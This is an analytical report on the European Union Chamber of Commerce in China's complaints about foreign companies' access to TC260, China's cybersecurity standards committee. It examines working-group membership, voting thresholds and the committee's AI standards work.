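# The European Chamber in China and foreign access to TC260's AI standards

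## The European Chamber, TC260 and Chinese standards

The European Union Chamber of Commerce in China (the European Chamber) is an association of European companies that do business in China. Its members must meet Chinese technical standards, and the Chamber has complained for years that they have too little say in writing them. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, writes some of these standards and now also covers the safety and security of artificial intelligence (AI).

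### The Chamber and its Position Paper

Fifty-one companies founded the Chamber in 2000. By 2023 it had more than 1,700 members in nine Chinese cities, according to its *European Business in China Position Paper 2023/2024* (2023). The Chamber's magazine, *EURObiz* (2026), puts membership at "over 1,600".

The Chamber runs on members' fees, with companies on its Advisory Council paying extra. Despite its name, it is not an EU institution. It says the European Commission and the Chinese authorities recognise it as the official voice of European business in China. That recognition gives it standing, but the Chamber is still an interested party. Its mission statement begins with "greater market access and a level playing field for European companies", and its members stand to gain if China does what it asks. Those members also apply for committee seats and attend drafting meetings, so their reports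 are useful if checked against other evidence.

The Chamber makes its case mainly in the Position Paper, a yearly volume of complaints and recommendations to the Chinese Government. According to *What kind of relationship does China want to have with foreign enterprises?*, a note from the Berlin think tank MERICS, 48 working groups, sub-groups, desks and forums spent nine months compiling the 1,058 recommendations in the 2023/2024 edition. The European Chamber (2025) counted more than 1,100 in the 2025/2026 edition. Yin and Chen (2026), in *China's increasingly position in global value chains makes it 'indispensable'*, covered the launch of the newest edition, 2026/2027, on 22 September 2026.

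The volume opens with an executive paper for national policymakers, followed by chapters on individual industries and on issues that affect several industries, such as standards. Each key recommendation includes a concern, an assessment and a list of requests, and may have an icon showing how many years the group has repeated the point.

Member companies write the chapters through the Chamber's working groups. A group's chair co-leads the writing, leads the advocacy meetings, recruits new members and speaks to the press. On 30 June 2026, the EU SME Centre, which advises small European firms, posted a confidential first draft of the chapter on small and medium-sized enterprises and asked for comments before the end of 3 July. Its *Call for Comments* (2026) describes the Position Paper as "a major lobbying document". The published chapters give the agreed position of the companies that took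 part. They show what those companies object to and how long they have objected, but not how many European firms share the problem, unless a survey supports the claim.

Three of the Chamber's groups are relevant here. The Standards and Conformity Assessment Working Group dates from 2008 and draws its members from industries as varied as cosmetics, construction, cars and medical equipment. When it writes about technical committees, it means all of China's, which numbered more than 1,330 in early 2026, according to Chinese figures in SESEC's *China Standardization* (2026). The European Commission, the European Free Trade Association and three European standards organisations fund SESEC, the Seconded European Standardization Expert in China, which gathers information on Chinese standards and does some lobbying. The Information and Communication Technology Working Group began in 2001 and includes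 telecoms vendors, service providers and digital content companies. In February 2016 the Chamber added a Cybersecurity Sub-working Group to it to follow security laws, standards and enforcement that affect several industries.

The sub-group's subject is the closest to TC260's own. A general complaint from the standards group applies to TC260 only if there is evidence that TC260 behaves like the other 1,300 or so committees.

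### TC260 and the authorities behind it

A Chinese technical committee has no legal personality. According to the Shenzhen Administration for Market Regulation's guide for prospective members, *如何申报国家级 TC 委员*, a committee plans, drafts and reviews the standards for one field, and its members should come from producers, businesses, users, consumers and public-interest groups. TC260 covers a wide field. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 Standards List* (2026) includes a data format for software bills of materials (inventories of a program's components) and requirements for auditing how companies protect personal information.

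TC260's English name is now the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity. Older documents call it the National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee, the name the Chamber still used in September 2023. *China's Approach to AI Standardisation* (Zhu, 2024) listed TC260 under "Cybersecurity" in August 2024. The old name still appears, for example in the headline of Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued Notice recommending 7 national standards*, which concerns a notice of February 2026.

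Two authorities oversee TC260. The Standardisation Administration of China (SAC), part of the State Administration for Market Regulation, manages the standards system as a whole. It approves projects, coordinates strategy and represents China in the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. The committees themselves report to the ministry for their sector, according to the Dutch institute Clingendael. The *全国数据标准化技术委员会章程* (2025), the charter of TC260's sister committee for data standards, TC609, sets out this division. SAC leads TC609, the National Data Administration guides its professional work, and the China Electronics Standardisation Institute (CESI) provides the secretariat.

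The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, appears to be TC260's guiding authority. In January 2016, a CAC vice minister presided over the first meeting of TC260's second committee, and the heads of CAC and the quality regulator gave the keynote speeches, according to *TC260 New Committee Opened To Foreign Participation* by USITO, an American technology industry office in Beijing. The agenda published by SESEC (2026) lists a CAC deputy director among the speakers at the plenary on 31 March 2026. This pattern fits the charter of TC609, although lists of speakers do not establish who holds which legal power. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is also involved in TC260, because one of its institutes, CESI, runs the secretariat, as Zhu points out.

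A company can help write a TC260 standard without having anyone on the committee that votes on it. Appointed members make up the full committee and cast its votes, while the specialised working groups admit whole organisations. In March 2026, TC260 publicly invited organisations to join WG9, its AI working group, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation on membership*. The committee and the working groups meet during a "Standards Week", which was held at least twice in 2025. The second, in Kunming in September, had a plenary, seven working group sessions and more than 900 Chinese participants, SESEC reported. In these sessions, the groups review proposals, drafts and texts that are out for comment.

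Like TC260, the AI subcommittee of SAC's information technology committee (SC42) writes AI standards, and MIIT set up its own AI committee in 2026.

### From proposal to publication

One project in TC260's programme, number 20260951-T-469, is meant to lay down how to sort AI applications into security classes and grades. In April 2026 it was "under drafting", according to SESEC's *National Standards Projects under TC260 as of Apr 2026* (2026). (Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so the same document can appear in English under either.)

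A project of this kind starts as a proposal, which needs the committee's backing before it goes to SAC. For example, another SAC committee, SAC/TC 608 for surface chemical analysis, considered five proposals at its July 2026 meeting. Its *第一届全国表面化学分析标准化技术委员会2026年度全体委员工作会议在京召开* (2026) reports that 27 of the 33 members attended. They questioned and debated the proposals, voted, and forwarded all five.

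SAC puts the projects it accepts into a plan with a deadline. In July 2025 TC260 announced one such plan, which set a deadline of 1 November 2026 for revising nine recommended standards. Several of TC260's working groups shared the work, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Standardisation Administration issued plan for recommended national standards*. The AI grading project had passed this step by April 2026, when it was on the list with its number.

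A lead organisation then runs the drafting. Under TC260's rules, as translated by SESEC, it has 30 days to call for participants on TC260's website and by other means. Only members of TC260 working groups may take part. They must attend the drafting meetings, make technical contributions and send technical staff who can stay for the whole process.

Sources differ on who leads the drafting of Chinese standards. Zhu found that the drafters of China's national AI standards were all companies or academic institutes, and calls the approach enterprise-led under state guidance. SESEC stresses the government's strong role, citing cybersecurity as an example. Both accounts can be true if the state chooses the projects and approves the results while companies write most of the text, which is roughly Clingendael's view. On that reading, a place among the drafters is valuable.

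Many Chinese companies take no part in drafting national standards either, so a foreign company's absence does not by itself prove discrimination. SESEC, citing Li Aixian, a former vice president of the China National Institute of Standardization, reports a survey of 1,533 listed "Little Giants", smaller Chinese firms that lead in some niche. More than half had never taken part in setting a national standard.

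Once the drafters have a full text, TC260 publishes it for public comment, and companies outside the working groups can then object or ask for changes. By that stage, however, other people have already chosen the draft's scope and structure. Two projects near the AI project on the April 2026 list had reached public comment, one on evaluating information about cyber threats and the other on firms that audit the protection of personal information.

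The drafters then prepare a text for review, and the committee votes on it. The surface chemistry committee reviewed 14 such texts in the same two-day meeting where it handled the five proposals. That pace suggests it was checking nearly finished texts more than rewriting them, although a cybersecurity committee may work differently. After the vote, the drafters revise the text again and give the secretariat a version for approval. The state makes the final decision through SAC, which approves, numbers and publishes the standard.

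### What binds and what does not

The prefix of a Chinese national standard shows whether it is legally binding. GB standards are mandatory, while GB/T standards are recommended, meaning voluntary. According to SESEC, a little over 2,500 of China's more than 50,000 national standards were mandatory in early 2026. TC260 writes both kinds. For example, GB 46864-2025, on removing data from electronic products, is mandatory, and GB/T 47020-2026, on the format for software bills of materials, is recommended.

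A mandatory standard can decide whether a product reaches the market. Since 1 July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于调整网络安全专用产品安全管理有关事项的公告* (2023), a notice co-signed by four other authorities, has required companies to obtain a certificate or a test result from a qualified body before selling the cybersecurity products listed in an official catalogue. The products must meet the mandatory requirements of national standards. The same month, the authorities expanded the catalogue from 11 product categories to 34, as the European Chamber noted.

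Recommended standards can have much the same effect. The Chamber's standards group reported in 2023 that authorities had based compulsory certification and licensing on some of them, and that market inspectors had checked products against them. Foreign companies then lose the safeguard of World Trade Organization rules, which oblige China to notify other members of proposed technical regulations at an early stage. The group complained that some recommended standards had become requirements without clear notice or enough time to adapt.

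The Cyberspace Administration of China's *网络安全标识管理办法* (2026) applies a milder form of pressure. It sets up a voluntary cybersecurity label for internet-connected products and encourages consumers to prefer products that carry it. The criteria for each kind of product come from national standards "or technical documents", so documents that are not national standards can also be used to determine which products qualify.

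TC260 issues its own documents without a GB or GB/T number, such as the AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024. Others are practice guidelines, which can serve as a first version of a standard. In June 2022, TC260 released a guideline on certifying companies that handle personal information across China's borders, to support a new certification scheme. The committee then began turning the guideline into a recommended national standard, and the draft was out for comment by 16 March 2023.

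## What the Chamber says about access to TC260

Most of the Chamber's writing on access to standards bodies concerns China's technical committees in general. Its information and communication technology (ICT) group has named TC260 in a complaint about cryptography, but in 2021 the same group listed TC260 among the bodies that were opening up. The Chamber has also complained about voting rights, though not in TC260 specifically.

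These points rest on the Position Papers from 2021/2022 to 2023/2024. The wording of the three later editions may differ.

### Three groups in one volume

Three Chamber groups raised access to standards bodies in the 2023/2024 edition, and they did not describe quite the same problem.

The European Chamber's standards group made the broadest case for access. It wrote that Chinese legislation already promises equal access to everyone with a stake in a standard, but that practice lags behind. It asked China to give interested companies fair access to every technical committee and all participants equal rights within them. It wanted foreign-invested enterprises (companies registered in China with full or partial foreign ownership) to be able to hold a committee's secretariat, lead the drafting of standards, comment on national standards strategy and take part in China's work in international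 bodies. It also wanted committees to disclose their membership requirements and fees.

It would be easier to let a foreign company lead the drafting of one standard, which would require no change to the committee, than to let it hold TC260's secretariat, which CESI would have to give up. The group did not say which secretariats it meant.

The group wrote that cases of a committee expressly denying a company a place "seem to have reduced" and now occur only in a few sectors, of which it named cryptography. In other sectors, its members still met what it called indirect barriers, which hinder a company without formally shutting it out. Its most concrete example involved local governments rather than national committees. When local governments commission research for a standard, their tenders often require staff with Chinese professional titles. Foreign firms may employ people who have the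 right knowledge and experience but lack the titles, and their applications often fail.

The European Chamber's ICT group said that WG3, TC260's working group on cryptography, and the Cryptography Standardisation Technical Committee, a separate industry body, had "long been closed to foreign participation". According to the group, WG3 had recently admitted two foreign-invested enterprises "as a goodwill gesture", while other international applications were still pending. The group hoped for equal access, arguing that European companies have to follow the resulting standards like everyone else.

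"Goodwill gesture" implies that WG3 let the two companies in at its own discretion, and that others could not count on the same treatment. The group did not identify the two companies or say whether they were European. It also did not say how many applications were waiting, how long they had waited, or whether WG3 had given reasons. The passage is good evidence that WG3 was selective in 2023, but it does not give enough information to calculate a refusal rate. The group also gave the point less prominence than its wording suggests. Its recommendation on cryptography ends with ten requests to the Chinese authorities, none of which is for access to WG3.

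The Cybersecurity Sub-working Group's complaint was the most strongly worded and the least detailed. As an example of discrimination, it wrote that it was "currently impossible" for international companies to enter certain security-related standards bodies, which it did not name. If it meant WG3, the claim conflicts with the ICT group's report, in the same volume, that two foreign companies had joined. The claim could still be true of the industry committee. The sub-group asked for an open platform where European businesses could take part in security rulemaking, and for China to treat multinationals with operations there as Chinese companies. Its list of requests did not include committee seats.

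The groups also disagreed about the expanded catalogue of cybersecurity products. The standards group cited it as an example of China putting its mandatory requirements in order, while the cybersecurity sub-group warned that the longer list could create "meaningless market access barriers". A view attributed to the Chamber may therefore come from one group and not be shared by another in the same volume.

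### What changed between 2021 and 2023

In all three annual editions, the standards group stated its concern in the same words and led with the same two requests, for fair access and equal rights, but it changed the supporting evidence.

In 2021 the group relied on a survey that the Chamber had published with MERICS that January, in which only 24 per cent of the member companies surveyed said they had full access to standards activities in China. The group also reported that some projects had charged foreign companies extra participation or sponsorship fees that were not in the projects' rules. In 2022 it dropped the 24 per cent figure and the account of the fees, but still asked for transparency about fees. It added a newer survey and the complaint about local projects.

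The group's wording on outright refusals became milder. In 2021 and 2022 it named cryptography and rail as sectors where committees still turned companies away. In 2023 it named only cryptography, although it still referred readers to the rail group's chapter for that industry's experience. The Chamber's research and development group softened its wording even more. In 2021 it wrote that most Chinese standards bodies allowed only "very limited participation" by international businesses. It dropped the word "very" in 2022 and the whole sentence in 2023.

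In 2023 the standards group also strengthened part of the text by adding a formal request to lead the drafting of standards. It dropped equal rights in drafting mandatory standards from its expectations, but its general request for equal rights already covers those.

The ICT group, by contrast, became more critical of access to TC260. In 2021 it credited China's standards reforms with giving international companies "full or greater access" to several important bodies, citing TC260 as one of three examples. It was pleased that WG3 had opened "to a certain extent, though still subject to strict review", and promised to keep watching. In 2023 it described WG3 as long closed, with two foreign companies as members and others waiting to join. Both accounts are consistent with a working group that had opened a little and then stalled. The change in the Chamber's tone is clearer than any change in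 access, because the group gave no number of foreign members in 2021 to compare with the two in 2023.

Standards also became a lower priority for the ICT group. In 2021 one of its key recommendations covered China's ICT regulations and standards, and included a request for "full and equal membership rights" in every ICT standards body. In 2022 the group dropped that recommendation and led with supply chain controls and market share. It cited a market report that put European vendors' share of China's 5G equipment market at 2.9 per cent at the end of 2021, compared with about 30 per cent in the 4G era. The group had praised the IMT-2020 Promotion Group, which works on 5G, for its openness in 2021, so better access to standards bodies had evidently not been enough to protect European sales.

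### The 2021 study

The newer survey came from Tim Rühlig's (2021) study *The Shape of Things to Come*, which examined how European companies take part in Chinese standard-setting and how China's influence on international standards is growing. The European Chamber (2021) published the study on 2 December with the Swedish Institute of International Affairs and the Swedish National China Centre.

The study drew on the Chamber's 2020 general business survey, a new questionnaire, and more than 30 interviews with people in business and government. In the 2020 survey, 37 per cent of respondents said they were involved in standards work in China. The new questionnaire was aimed at member companies of that kind. It is therefore suited to asking what happens inside committees, but not to counting companies that a committee turned away or that never applied, because they were less likely to be in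 the sample.

The sample may have been very small. The Chamber's 2022/2023 Position Paper summarises the results as percentages without giving the number of respondents. It reports that technical standards were important to 54.8 per cent of respondents when they assessed investments, and that 67.7 per cent planned to maintain or increase the resources they devoted to standards work in China. These percentages would match 17 and 21 companies out of 31, although they also fit some larger samples. If there were 31 respondents, a single company would shift a result by about three percentage points.

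Rühlig found nine obstacles, which vary by industry:

- formal barriers to joining working groups
- informal rules that limit foreign-invested enterprises' share of the votes
- exclusion from the coordination of information
- restricted access to technical leadership posts
- a lack of information and transparency
- high participation fees
- monopolistic markets that result from preferential treatment
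- hidden political agendas
- weak protection of intellectual property

The executive summary gives no percentage for any of them, so readers can't tell from it whether limits on votes troubled most respondents or only a handful.

Jörg Wuttke, then the Chamber's president, told reporters that discussions in one Chinese working group on telecoms standards sometimes took place outside the group, leaving its foreign members "with our nose against the window". A company in that position can belong to a working group and still miss important discussions. Wuttke's example is about telecoms and does not show that TC260's working groups operate in the same way.

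The study's findings on ICT do not show how open TC260 is to European companies either. Rühlig lists ICT, along with construction and petrochemicals, among the fields where reform has given European companies more opportunities to shape standards. The announcement of the study also lists ICT, with cars and rail, among the strategic sectors where many companies meet direct and indirect barriers. Both can be true of an industry with many standards bodies, some more open than others, and TC260 could be among the most open or the least.

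European companies are partly responsible for their own absence. According to Rühlig, a foreign company that wants to influence a Chinese standard needs, among other things, standards expertise, local research and development, Chinese language skills, good government contacts and a reasonable market share. It can hire experts and Chinese speakers, but contacts and market share are harder to get. Table.Media's *EU Chamber of Commerce* (2021), a news report on the survey, noted that the companies lacked expertise. Wuttke himself said that members "should be investing a lot more" in standards work. The study therefore supports the Chamber's claim that barriers exist, but not the idea that barriers alone explain the European absence.

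### Voting rights

The Chamber has written little about voting rights, and what it has written concerns Chinese committees as a whole. In 2021 the standards group reported the three main reasons companies gave in the MERICS survey for lacking access: unclear procedures, unavailable information and "the inability to obtain full voting rights". In 2022 and 2023 the group no longer mentioned votes in its text on access, and referred readers to Rühlig's survey for the remaining obstacles.

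Rühlig's wording describes a somewhat different problem, an informal limit on the foreign share of votes. Such a limit affects foreign companies as a group, whereas a lack of full voting rights weakens a single company's position relative to other members. A committee could keep to the limit and still give every foreign member a full vote, by admitting few of them. EURObiz (2022) reprinted the point in Rühlig's terms. Official figures relayed by SESEC put the foreign share of seats across all committees at 6.0 per cent at the end of 2023, but a low share does not prove that such a limit exists.

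The ICT group came closest to discussing voting rights in TC260 in 2021, when it asked for full and equal membership rights in all ICT standards bodies, in both committees and working groups. Full members of a technical committee can vote, so the request implicitly covers votes. But the group had just cited TC260 as a good example and was asking for the same progress in other bodies. When it did criticise TC260, in 2023, it complained that companies could not join WG3. A seat in WG3 would not bring a vote in the full committee.

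In these editions, the Chamber complained about limits on voting in Chinese committees generally and about lack of access to one TC260 working group. Saying that it complains of unequal voting rights in TC260 therefore overstates its position.

### When voluntary standards become conditions

The Chamber's complaint about access is closely linked to its complaint that authorities enforce recommended standards, because a company has less need for a say in a standard it is free to ignore.

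In 2021 the standards group pointed to the China Compulsory Certificate, a mark that many products need before they can be sold. The standards behind it incorporate many recommended, or voluntary, standards, which China usually does not notify to the World Trade Organization. The group wrote that many of these are purely Chinese and may differ significantly from their international counterparts. A foreign manufacturer may therefore learn late that it has to redesign or retest a product. The ICT group added that building voluntary standards into compulsory testing was a particular problem in cybersecurity. That is TC260's field, although the group did not name the committee on this point.

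From 2022, the standards group made separate requests about recommended standards. It asked authorities not to implement them as mandatory standards, and not to refer to them in law enforcement or market inspections. If authorities must make a recommended standard compulsory, the group asked them to notify it as they would a mandatory standard and give companies enough time to adapt. This last request is a fallback that would give companies the safeguards of a mandatory standard if the practice continues.

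Cryptography provides the most detailed case, and it is also the field in which the Chamber says TC260 kept foreign companies out. The European Chamber's ICT and cybersecurity groups described its parts separately in 2023, but they fit together:

1. WG3 and the industry committee write cryptography standards with little or no foreign participation. Some of these require systems to comply with Chinese national and industry standards, and refer to international ones only where a system has to connect globally.
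2. Some cybersecurity standards then make compliance with recommended cryptography standards compulsory. They also require products that the State Cryptography Administration has approved or certified, even though the law does not put those products on its list for mandatory certification.
3. Foreign companies struggle to get the certificates. No international chipmaker had obtained one for security chips, the ICT group reported, while Chinese chipmakers had passed the equivalent European evaluations, one of them within three months.
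4. Customers start to insist on certified technology. By January 2023 one major Chinese mobile operator required new eSIM products (SIM cards built into a device) to contain only officially certified algorithms, and two others were considering the same rule.

At the end of this chain, a foreign supplier can lose a sale without breaking any law, which is why the ICT group called the eSIM requirement a de facto barrier to market entry. A seat in WG3 would have let the supplier argue for international algorithms at the first step, before the later requirements were built on the standard. It would not have solved the supplier's problem directly, because WG3 does not issue certificates or buy eSIMs.

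Standards can also extend a duty beyond the limits set in law. China's revised cryptography regulations limited compulsory security assessments to critical information infrastructure, and the ICT group welcomed this. A separate scheme sorts all networks into five protection levels. The cybersecurity sub-group feared that the scheme's rules and standards would extend the requirements for critical infrastructure to many more networks. The ICT group had the same worry about networks at level three, which it called "vast in number".

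The Chamber is thus asking the authorities for two separate remedies, to keep recommended standards voluntary and to give foreign companies access to the drafting. Companies could decline to follow a voluntary standard they had no part in writing, so a committee seat would matter less to them. Access to the drafting matters much more if the authorities continue to enforce recommended standards, because a foreign company's best chance to change a requirement comes before it becomes binding.

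## How much say foreign firms have

A foreign company can influence a TC260 standard in four ways, but only a seat on the full committee gives it a vote on whether the standard passes.

| Kind of say | Who can have it | What it allows | Vote in the full committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat on the full committee | Appointed individuals who work for organisations established in China | Deciding which proposals go forward and which finished drafts pass | Yes |
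| Membership of a working group | Organisations that TC260 admits | Reviewing proposals and drafts, and joining drafting teams | No |
| Place among the drafters | Members of TC260's working groups | Writing the text and answering comments on it | No |
| Public comment | Anyone | Objecting to a published draft or asking for changes | No |

### What each kind of say allows

*Analysis of the National Standards Management System and Mechanism* (Che, Du and Pang, 2024) explains that a proposal for a recommended standard must go to a vote of all the committee's members. Since March 2023, the members have had to review the finished draft at a meeting, in person or online, because the rules no longer allow review by correspondence.

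The seats belong to individuals. According to the Shenzhen Administration for Market Regulation, an applicant needs at least five years' work in the field and a recommendation from their employer, which must be legally established in China. A European company with no Chinese subsidiary therefore can't recommend anyone. Applicants for national committees normally also need a senior professional title or a post of equivalent rank. Accepting equivalent rank should help foreign companies, whose staff often lack the Chinese titles that local tenders require.

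Working group members who help draft a standard can use the rules to support their arguments. SESEC's *Administrative Measures for National Standards* (2022), a translation of the current rules, lists what drafters must submit with their text: a comparison with similar international or foreign standards, reasons for not adopting an international standard if they have not done so, and a record of how they dealt with major objections. A foreign company on the drafting team can therefore argue for the international standard while the other drafters still have to justify departing from it.

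Some drafters also vote on their own work. Che and colleagues point out that drafters who sit on a technical committee must take part in its review and vote. The translated rule that "drafters shall not undertake technical review" applies to the expert panels that review standards in fields with no committee. A Chinese company with a committee seat can therefore write a standard and then help pass it, while a foreign company that belongs only to the working group can take part only in the writing.

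Outsiders can comment at two points. The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) posts a planned project for at least 30 days before approving it, and the committee later publishes the full draft, generally for at least 60 days. SAC's *Foreign-funded Enterprises Participate in The Work of China Standardization* (2017), a set of slides, also invites companies to use the first notice to register their interest in taking part.

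Even then, the application already includes a draft. Committees generally have 18 months from the project plan to submit a recommended standard for approval, with one possible six-month extension. Che and colleagues conclude that proposers need to do the technical comparison and testing before the project starts. This is a sensible way to meet the deadline, but it means that proposers settle more of the content before outsiders see anything.

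Drafters accept each comment in full or in part, or reject it with reasons. A review institution working for SAC later checks how they handled major objections. A company that comments can therefore expect an answer, but it can't make the drafters change the text.

The European Chamber used this route in December 2016, when it sent TC260 its members' comments on three draft standards for rating how "secure and controllable" processors, operating systems and office software were. In *Submission of Comments to TC260 on Secure & Controllable Standards* (2016), a notice on its website, the Chamber asked for clarification of the status of these recommended standards, among other things. By then a few American companies were on the committee.

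### TC260's first foreign members

Foreign companies could take part in TC260 only as observers until 2016. When its second committee first met that January, membership had grown from 48 to 81, and four foreign companies were full members for the first time, according to USITO, which did not name them.

In August 2016, the *Wall Street Journal* named Microsoft, Cisco, Intel and IBM as firms that China had admitted to TC260 and that could now take an active part in drafting standards, according to Telecompaper's *China cybersecurity body welcomes foreigh tech companies* (2016). Microsoft and Cisco confirmed that they were members. Intel and IBM did not respond to SC Magazine.

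SAC's slides from June 2017 list Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Symantec as examples of American companies in TC260. That supports the press reports on three of the four names, but not on Intel. Intel may have left by then or held a different kind of membership, or SAC may have chosen other examples. The slide does not show which companies were full members.

All five companies are American. SAC was giving American examples, so the lack of European names on its slide is weak evidence. But the press reports named four companies, and USITO had counted four full foreign members, so European companies probably held none of the first full seats.

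A CAC vice minister chaired the committee, and its seven vice-chairmen were senior officials from CAC, the industry and public security ministries, the State Secrecy Bureau and three other bodies. The other members were mostly officials and people from Chinese technology companies, according to The Paypers' *China takes new move in drafting cybersecurity rules*.

TC260's current number of foreign-invested members does not appear to be public. SAC publishes national totals, which at least show what is typical.

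### What four votes can do

SESEC reports that SAC counted 3,333 committee members from foreign-invested enterprises at the end of June 2025. That was 184 fewer than at the end of 2023, although total committee membership had grown by roughly 3,000. The table adds SAC's figures for 2016. Its last two rows are averages calculated from the published numbers.

| | End of 2016 | End of 2023 | June 2025 |
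|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-invested members | 2,541 | 3,517 | 3,333 |
| Share of all members | 5.7% | 6.0% | 5.4% |
| Committees with any such members | more than 600 | 821 | 791 |
| Share of all committees | about half | 61.4% | 58% |
| Average members per committee | 35 | 44 | 45 |
| Average foreign-invested members, where there are any | about 4 | 4.3 | 4.2 |

Foreign companies sit on more committees than they did in 2016, but they still have only about four seats on each. Because the committees have grown, those seats now make up about 9 per cent of an average committee, down from about 12 per cent.

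Four votes are far too few to block a standard. Under SAC's draft regulations of June 2016, a standard passes if two-thirds vote for it and less than a quarter vote against, according to the American National Standards Institute's *SAC Announces Draft Methods for the Administration of National Technical Committees* (2016).

In a committee of 45 where everyone votes, that means at least 30 votes in favour and no more than 11 against. Twelve votes against would stop the standard, so the four foreign-invested members would need eight allies. They could also withhold their support without voting against, but 16 members would have to do so. If the quarter is calculated from only the members who vote, low turnout helps the opposition, but four votes would be enough only if 16 or fewer members voted, a far lower turnout than the surface chemistry committee had in July 2026.

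The thresholds come from a draft, and the final regulations may differ. SESEC's *Standardisation law*, a list of Chinese rules, dates the committee regulations to October 2020. Che and colleagues give some indirect support for the two-thirds figure by writing that the expert panels' threshold of three-quarters in favour is stricter than the committees'. If the limit on votes against were "no more than" a quarter instead of "less than" a quarter, it would make no difference with 45 members, because a quarter of 45 is not a whole number.

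In TC260 the four companies were even further from a veto. If all 81 members voted, stopping a standard would have taken 21 votes against, so the four would have needed 17 more from a committee made up mostly of officials and Chinese companies. They held 4.9 per cent of the seats, close to the 2016 national average of 5.7 per cent, but that average includes committees with no foreign-invested members. On committees that had such members, they typically held about twice the share they had in TC260.

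National averages are a poor guide to TC260 for other reasons too. About 70 per cent of foreign-invested members at the end of 2023 sat on committees for industry and construction, where foreign manufacturers have long been active. The number of foreign-invested members also varies widely between committees. TC124, which covers industrial measurement and automation, had 59 in 2017, with Siemens, Schneider and ABB among the companies represented. TC260's own figure may have risen or fallen considerably since 2016.

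Counting votes also understates what a member can do, because a committee member hears about proposals early, can question drafters in the meeting and may persuade Chinese companies that have the same technical problem. The value of this access depends on whether the discussion is open. The US-China Business Council's *China in International Standards Setting* (2020), based on interviews with more than 30 member companies and others, mentions reports that lead drafters in some Chinese standards bodies, which it does not name, had already decided on the outcome. Participants who believe this are less likely to object.

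### The Chinese reply

SAC has answered complaints about access by saying that foreign companies already take part in Chinese standards work. In its statement of 11 July 2025, it said their representatives had worked on standards at every stage, from early research to revision, and had gone from giving technical advice to being more actively involved. It added that some foreign companies had noticed the system becoming more inclusive.

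The statement is good evidence that China's committees are not closed to foreign companies in general, but weaker evidence that those companies' influence is growing. SAC gave no figures for how often foreign companies led a project or changed a draft, and the figures it did give had fallen since 2023. SESEC describes the fall as slight and suggests that European companies monitor it. A drop of 5 per cent in 18 months could come from companies leaving China or losing interest as easily as from committees turning them away.

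In 2017 SAC also compared the foreign share of committee seats with the foreign share of companies. Foreign-invested enterprises made up about 1 per cent of China's 12.59 million companies but had 5.7 per cent of the seats. The foreign share of sales or research in each committee's field would be a fairer comparison, because most of the 12.59 million companies would never want to write a national standard. By that measure, foreign companies would probably look less over-represented in fields where they are strong.

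Chinese law supports the Chamber's position in principle. Article 15 of the Foreign Investment Law, in force since January 2020, guarantees foreign-invested enterprises equal participation in setting standards. The State Council, China's cabinet, repeated the promise in its Opinions of 13 August 2023 on attracting foreign investment. SAC had already stated in slides in 2017 that domestic and foreign-invested enterprises had equal rights in setting standards.

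None of these texts guarantees a company a seat. In July 2016, SAC official Yu Qian explained the draft committee regulations at a meeting in Beijing attended by the Chamber and others. She said that foreign-invested, state-owned and private Chinese companies would all have the same opportunities to join, ANSI reported. A committee could meet that commitment and still reject most applicants, as long as it judged them all by the same criteria. The Chamber's request for published membership requirements matters because outsiders can check for equal treatment only if the committee publishes its criteria and explains its refusals.

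The Chamber was disappointed with the Opinions a year later. For the *European Union Chamber of Commerce in China Position Paper 2024/2025* (2024), it asked its 50 working groups, sub-groups and forums and its seven local chapters what progress they had seen. They reported little progress, mostly on measures that made no great difference to business. Their assessment covered the Opinions as a whole, including matters such as public procurement, so it does not show that the promise on standards has failed.

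### Security and reciprocity

China has a plausible reason to keep some groups closed. TC260's work includes standards for protecting critical infrastructure, and discussing them could reveal weaknesses in Chinese networks. A foreign company might come under pressure to share what it learned with its home government. Clingendael expects the Chinese government to keep control of mandatory standards in areas related to national security and in technologies such as AI.

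This is a better argument for keeping particular documents secret than for excluding foreign companies from a whole working group. The state already approves every project and every final text, and could still do so if foreign companies took part. Most of the resulting standards are public, and foreign products have to meet them. An open process can produce a secure standard even in cryptography. The United States chose its main encryption standard, AES, through an open international competition, and the winning design came from two Belgians. WG3 has admitted two foreign-invested enterprises, so TC260 evidently does not consider every foreign member too great a risk.

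TC260 also has an international role, which complicates the case for equal membership. According to the US-China Business Council, it is the Chinese counterpart of SC27, the international subcommittee on information security. Each country has one vote in such bodies, and its national committee agrees on a position beforehand. A European company with a full say in TC260 could therefore help shape China's position as well as its home country's. China might reasonably object to that, although it could limit foreign members' role in international votes and still give them a full say in domestic standards.

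China could also point to the EU's own rules. Regulation 2022/2480, adopted in December 2022, reserves certain decisions in the European standards organisations for representatives of national standards bodies, including whether to accept a European Commission request for a standard and whether to adopt the resulting standard. The change mattered most at ETSI, the European telecoms standards organisation, where companies vote directly and many members come from outside Europe. A Chinese official could fairly ask why European companies should have a vote in TC260 when the EU has taken some votes away from Chinese companies at ETSI.

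The EU rule is only partly comparable. It applies to standards that the Commission has requested, and it takes the decision away from European and foreign companies alike, whereas TC260 gives votes to some companies and not others. Foreign companies can still take part in the technical work on those standards, and their European subsidiaries can try to influence the national bodies that vote.

Reciprocity therefore supports some of the Chamber's requests better than others. If China copied the EU's approach, Chinese institutions would keep the final vote, but foreign companies could join the working groups and help write the drafts. European companies would give up little, since a handful of votes can't block a standard, and they would gain a stronger claim to places in groups such as WG3.

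## How the complaint applies to TC260's AI standards

The Chamber does not appear to have complained publicly about access to TC260's AI work. Applying its complaint to AI means inferring from what it says about Chinese committees in general and about WG3, the cryptography group. That inference is reasonable for drafting and agenda-setting, but weaker for votes, which decide less in AI than the Chamber suggests, and for admission, because TC260's new AI working group has had foreign-invested members from the start.

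### What the Chamber has said about AI

The Chamber released its *European Union Chamber of Commerce in China Position Paper 2024/2025* on 11 September 2024, two days after TC260 published the AI Safety Governance Framework. Jens Eskelund, the Chamber's president, described the volume as the result of six months' work, so the groups had almost certainly finished their chapters before they could read the Framework. But they could have commented on TC260's first requirements for generative AI services, which dated from February.

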